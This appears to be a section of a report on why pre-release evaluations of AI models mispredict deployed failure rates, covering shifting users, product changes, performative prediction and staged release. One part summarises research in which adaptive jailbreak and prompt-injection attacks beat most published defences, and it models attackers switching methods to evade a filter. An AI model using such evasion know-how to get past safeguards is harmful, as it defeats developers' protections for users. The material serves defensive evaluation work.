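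Suppose a developer grades a random million of a model's replies from May and finds 200 failures, or 20 per 100,000. The 95% interval runs from about 17 to 23. Grading every reply from May would remove the sampling error, but the rate in June could still be 40 per 100,000. Deming concluded that nobody can calculate how likely a decision based on an analytic study is to be wrong, because we can't collect enough data to predict future conditions.

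One reply is that analytic problems do have intervals. *Process, Population, and Sample* (Champ, 2022) treats Deming's analytic methods as ordinary estimation of a process, for which statisticians have standard formulas. These formulas work if the process stays the same, but Deming worried that it would change.

A better objection is that the population stays nearly the same over a short period. Next week's ChatGPT users will mostly be this week's, with similar questions, so a forecast for next week is close to an enumerative study. Deming describes a similar case from his own work, in which two years of tests on a railway showed little relation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight of iron ore in each car. The company's engineers and accountants were confident that this would hold for the next couple of years, and used the result. Deming agreed that it was useful,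 but noted that their confidence came from knowing the railway, not from statistical theory.

Short-term forecasts for AI models can rest on similar knowledge. A developer can also widen its interval to reflect how far earlier forecasts missed. OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour, for example, were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, so a range around 20 per 100,000 that reflected this error would be much wider than 17 to 23. But this assumes the next release will resemble the last few, and the forecast matters most when a new model can do something its predecessors could not. Williams and colleagues warn that their results with successive GPT-5 models are not evidence that the method would work for such a model.

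Deming also thought that analytic studies need a different design. A wheat trial on a random sample of the world's arable land would be spread so thinly over soils and climates that it would yield only a worldwide average, "nigh useless" to a farmer choosing a variety. He recommended testing in deliberately chosen, widely different conditions. If one variety is clearly better in all of them, the farmer can choose it without forecasting the weather. Similarly, if a developer's new model fails less often than the old one on very different kinds of request, the developer can argue for releasing it without predicting the mix of requests it will receive.

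### New users

ChatGPT's early users were not much like its later ones. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, covers the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Growth was faster in lower-income countries. According to figures from the paper that Belshaw quotes in *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*, about 80% of active users had typically masculine first names in the first few months, compared with 48% by June 2025.

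The mix of requests changed as well. Between June 2024 and June 2025, ChatGPT use grew about five-fold and the share unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. Work use therefore nearly tripled, but its share fell from 47% to 27% because other use grew about seven-fold. An evaluation weighted to match the June 2024 mix would have given work too much weight a year later.

Claude's users changed within three months. In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compares samples of conversations from November 2025 and February 2026. On Claude.ai, the consumer product, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes part of the change to winter holidays and part to a wave of sign-ups that brought in more casual users. The newest users' typical requests included haikus, sports scores and food for a party, while those of the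 longest-standing users included AI research and startup fundraising.

Part of this variation is regular and easy to allow for. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), personal use makes up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax-related requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A developer that samples only in May will therefore collect few tax questions and may badly underestimate how many wrong tax answers its model will give the following April. Sampling for a whole year would fix this, but the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

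### What people ask as they gain experience

Existing users change their requests too. OpenAI's summary of the ChatGPT study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, notes that groups of users who joined at the same time became more active as models improved and they discovered new uses. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the falling share of work requests mainly to changes within these groups, so the mix of requests would have shifted even if no new users had joined.

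Anthropic's March report compares people who signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced group used Claude more for work and brought it tasks that require more education. Claude also rated their conversations as successful about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was about 3 points between users doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 after further adjustments for the model, type of use and country.

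This comparison is weaker evidence of learning than it looks, because it compares different people at one time. Early adopters may have been more skilled from the start, and those who got poor results may have left. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by following the same employees over time. They find that employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. But Anthropic's staff are very unusual users, and the tools were improving over the same period.

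Users' learning can raise or lower a model's failure rate. People who get better at explaining what they want will see fewer failures on a given task, and may then try tasks on which the model fails more often. An uplift study that gives its participants a few hours of training measures them early in this process.

### Tools, instructions and fine-tuning

A model's weights can stay the same while the product around them changes. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) found that the share of Claude.ai conversations in which people worked with the model, instead of handing over the task, rose by 5 percentage points to 52%. During the same period, the company added file creation, memory that lasts between conversations, and reusable instructions for particular workflows. Anthropic suggests these features may have caused the shift, but it had no comparison group of users without them.

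The June report from Anthropic comes closer to isolating the effect of the product. It compares chat and Cowork, a product for office tasks, with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The median conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. People also left more decisions to the model in Claude Code, by an average of 0.37 points on a five-point scale. Among conversations with Sonnet-class models, the gap was still 0.26 points. Different people may choose Claude Code, so the software may not account for the whole gap.

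A drop from 13 rounds to one also changes what an evaluation should count. A failure rate per reply made sense when a person read each reply and could object to it. If an agent takes hundreds of steps after one prompt, an early mistake can spoil all the later steps before anyone looks.

Users may also come to check less of a model's work. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, and many had started building tools to monitor the agents instead. If a 2025 evaluation relied on a person catching most errors, its results might not hold for the same model at the same company a year later.

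Fine-tuning and new instructions can change which conversations a model receives as well as how it behaves. A company that fine-tunes a general model to be a warm companion will get more conversations about loneliness than the original developer did, and the developer's evaluation may have included very few such conversations.

### Attackers and safeguards

Unlike most users, attackers have a reason to care which of a developer's safeguards are working, and they will switch to another approach when their current one stops working.

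Suppose 1,000 harmful requests a week use approach A, 100 use approach B, and all of them succeed. The developer adds a filter that stops 99% of A but none of B, then tests it by replaying last week's requests. 10 of A and all 100 of B get through, so the success rate falls from 100% to 10%. After the release, half of the people using A switch to B. Now 5 of the 500 remaining A requests succeed, along with all 600 B requests, so the success rate is 55%, even though the filter still stops 99% of A and none of B.

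Research on jailbreaks shows how large this effect can be. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Earlier evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Attacks that the researchers adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers were skilled and set out to break each defence, so 90% is not an estimate of how often real attackers succeed. But the results show that stopping a fixed set of old attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop new ones.

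In the example, the filter would stop 990 requests in the first week and 495 after people had switched. A developer that counted only blocked requests might conclude that misuse had halved, when successful misuse had risen from 110 requests to 605.

Safeguards can still reduce harm, because some attackers give up and those who continue may need more skill or time. The developer can measure how much effort its own testers need to get past the safeguards. This is a better guide than the success rate of last year's attacks, though real attackers may find a method that the testers missed.

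### When the model changes its own traffic

Some changes in who uses a model and what they ask would happen whichever model the developer released, such as the rise in tax questions before each year's filing deadline. Others depend on the release. A better coding model attracts more programmers, and a stricter filter drives attackers to other models. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) formalizes this kind of dependence. One of its examples is a bank that charges higher interest to people it expects to default. The higher payments make default more likely, so the prediction helps cause the outcome it predicted.

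Their central idea is to make the data distribution a function of the deployed model. Write D(M) for the mix of requests that arrives when model M is in use, and R(M, D) for M's failure rate on mix D. Replaying old conversations before a release gives an estimate of

R(new model, D(old model))

but users will experience

R(new model, D(new model)).

Suppose people send the old model 900 easy requests and 100 hard ones each day. It fails on 1% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, or 29 of the 1,000 requests (2.9%). The new model fails on only 0.5% of easy requests and 12% of hard ones. On the old model's traffic, its failure rate would be 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 12% = 1.65%.

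Suppose a new model fails on 0.5% of easy requests and 12% of hard ones. A forecast that assumes users will keep sending 900 easy requests and 100 hard ones gives an overall failure rate of 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 12% = 1.65%. But once people discover that the new model can do harder things, they send 600 hard requests along with the same 900 easy ones. Hard requests now make up 40% of the total, and the failure rate becomes 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 12% = 5.1%. That is about three times the forecast and well above the old model's rate, although the new model improved on every type of request.

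The new model is clearly better on the new traffic, where the old model would have failed 8.6% of the time. Users also get 528 successful answers to hard requests each day instead of 80. But the number of failures has risen from 29 a day to about 77. If a failure on a hard request can injure someone, the developer needs to know the higher number before it releases the model.

The transport formula could have given the right answer here, because the new model's failure rate on each type of request was the same before and after release. But the formula takes the 60/40 mix as an input, and that mix arose only as a result of the release.

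Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best available choice for the data that its own deployment produces. Suppose the developer can release the new model as it stands (version A) or tune it for hard requests (version B). B fails on 2% of easy requests and 8% of hard ones, and because it is better at hard requests, it attracts still more of them:

| | Old traffic, 10% hard | Traffic with A, 40% hard | Traffic with B, 60% hard |
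|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of A | 1.65% | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Failure rate of B | 2.6% | 4.4% | 5.6% |

A developer who looks at the old traffic will choose A. After release, 40% of requests are hard and B would do better, so A is not stable. If the developer switches to B, the share of hard requests rises to 60%. B is still better for that traffic, so the developer has no reason to switch back, and B is stable.

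Stability does not guarantee a lower failure rate in use. The stable version, B, fails 5.6% of the time on its own traffic, while A fails 5.1% of the time on its own. Choosing the version with the lowest failure rate in use would be no better a rule than choosing the stable one, because a developer could lower that rate by making a model so limited that people trust it only with easy requests. A failure rate needs to be reported with some account of what people were able to do with the model.

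*Performative Prediction* also proves that repeated retraining on the latest data converges to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data move for a given change in the model, and γ and β describe the curvature and smoothness of the function that training minimises. The proof requires that function to have a single well-defined minimum, which it does not have for large neural networks. The basic theory also assumes that the data depend only on the current model, but real users remember the previous model and may be using a competitor's. The theory is therefore more useful for identifying what a forecast leaves out than for calculating the size of the omission.

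Economists met this problem much earlier. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that they could not rely on relationships estimated under one government policy to predict the effects of another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. The usual example is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In past data, unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. But if a government deliberately keeps inflation high to create jobs, workers and firms start to expect it and set wages accordingly, and the extra jobs disappear.

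An overall failure rate from the last model's traffic is that kind of relationship, and releasing a new model is the change in policy. Lucas's remedy was to base forecasts on things the policy does not change, such as people's preferences. For an AI model, the failure rate on a narrowly defined type of request is more likely to hold across releases than the overall rate. A developer could also look for signs of what people want but do not yet ask for, such as tasks they tried once and abandoned. Requests within a narrow type can still change, though, because someone who trusts a model more may ask it the same legal question with fewer details and check the answer less.

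How much this matters in practice is an empirical question for both economists and AI developers. Between two successive ChatGPT models, the change in conversations alone would have thrown forecasts off by at most a factor of about 2.5. The factor is 3.1 in the example above, where the share of hard requests rises from 10% to 40%. Nobody knows in advance whether a particular release will change traffic that much.

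### Releasing in stages

Nobody can sample requests to a new model before people use it, so developers can release the model in stages. A small group gets access first, and the developer expands access if nothing goes wrong. This gives the developer real requests to the new model, including kinds that don't appear in any older conversations, while exposing few people to any failures.

Who is in the group determines which problems an early release to a small group can detect. If the developer invites volunteers or its longest-standing customers, they will differ from later users, much as the first utilities to adopt Opower's energy letters differed from later ones. Anthropic's figures suggest that such a group would bring harder tasks and have more success with them. Choosing the group at random from all users removes this difference. It also lets the developer compare the old and new models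 in the same week, so that holidays and news events affect both equally. In the worked example, a random 1% of users would eventually reveal the failure rate of 5.1%.

Releasing a model to a limited group first will reveal how people use it only eventually, because they need time to find out what it can do. Deming warned that maintenance problems may not show up in a three-week test of a machine but "may cause grief and regret after a few months". A short limited release will also miss effects that depend on everyone having access. People copy prompts from one another, companies build products on a model once it is generally available, and a jailbreak that one person publishes can reach every user. The group may not include attackers, and very rare failures will probably not appear in it.

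A staged release also protects people only if the developer can stop it, and a developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them.

### Sampling again after release

A developer can keep drawing random samples after the full release. This turns one analytic question into a series of enumerative ones, such as what the failure rate was in June, July or August. Each has a sampling frame and a valid interval. The developer still has to predict September's rate, but it can use recent data and will soon find out whether it was wrong.

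Repeated samples are good at detecting changes in fairly common failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 failures per 100,000 replies, a developer would need to grade about 400,000 replies in each period, which is feasible with an automatic grader but not with human graders. For a failure a hundred times rarer, detecting the same proportional rise would take about 40 million replies per period.

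If the developer also records the type of each request, it can work out why a rate changed. In the worked example, the rate rose from 2.9% to 5.1%. The better model lowered it by 1.25 percentage points, and the harder requests raised it by 3.45. Without that record, the developer might wrongly conclude that the new model was worse and withdraw it.

The samples can't detect failures in traffic that the developer does not keep or may not read. Williams and colleagues point out that a change in privacy settings can alter which conversations are available, so the sampling frame may shift between samples. The logs also don't show what happened afterwards, such as whether a user followed dangerous medical advice in a reply.

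Some of those harms reach the developer through complaints and incident reports, but these are hard to turn into rates. Lin and colleagues describe the same difficulty with automated vehicles. US regulators collect crash reports, but these can be incomplete or duplicated, and a company whose cars drive more miles will have more crashes to report. California has also changed what companies must report, so its figures from different years are not directly comparable. If an AI developer's incident reports double in a year when its traffic triples, its product may have become safer, or its users may have become less likely to report incidents.

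Outsiders can do much less of this because a handful of companies hold the data on real use, as Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges. Readers usually have to take the developer's word for how its traffic has changed. The developer of an open-weight model may not know either, because people run the model on their own computers.

### Triggers for retesting

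Full evaluations are expensive, so developers need rules for when to repeat them. A repeat can be triggered by an event, such as a new tool, a change to the model's standing instructions, a round of fine-tuning, or the publication of a new jailbreak. It can also be triggered by a measurement, such as a large change in the share of medical requests. Event triggers can work before any harm occurs because the developer knows, for example, when it is about to add a tool. But they cannot cover changes the developer does not hear about, such as a customer connecting the model to a hospital's records.

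A rule that triggers new tests has to allow for ordinary variation. If it applied whenever personal use moved by 10 points, it would require new tests every weekend. Comparing each Saturday with earlier Saturdays avoids that, but it can miss a slow change, since each week looks much like the last. The developer should also compare current traffic with traffic at the time of the original evaluation.

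The share of use in a broad category can stay the same while the use itself changes. On Claude.ai, work made up about 46% of use in both November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell by 7 points and personal use rose by 7. Anthropic also found that coding was moving from Claude.ai to its interface for developers, and that the share of the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19%. A trigger based on the share of work would not have detected any of these changes.

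### Claims with an expiry date

A developer can also limit its claim to the conditions it tested. An airline once told Deming that its new aircraft would have had 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions". He then resolved to make the experts on his own projects specify in advance the range of conditions they would test, and explain that the results would be valid only within that range. For a deployed model, such a claim might be: "In ChatGPT conversations eligible for review between 1 and 31 May, this version, with these tools, gave unsafe medical advice in 20 of every 100,000 replies."

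Limiting a claim lets readers see when they have gone beyond the evidence and are guessing, though it does not detect anything itself. If a hospital wants to use the model in September, someone has to explain why May's figure should still apply and why patients resemble ChatGPT's users. Regulators could require that explanation. Mukundan and colleagues propose a "Validity Case", in which an institution states a claim, the evidence for it and the uses that the evidence permits. The institution would also state in advance what it will do if the justification fails, such as narrow the permitted use, withdraw the claim or reconsider past decisions.

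A limited claim is still not enough for a release decision, because the developer has to make a prediction about people who have not used the model yet. The developer can limit the harm from a wrong prediction by releasing the model in stages and keeping the ability to withdraw it. But when misuse could have irreversible consequences, acting after the first failure may be too late, so the developer needs evidence about the worst case before release.
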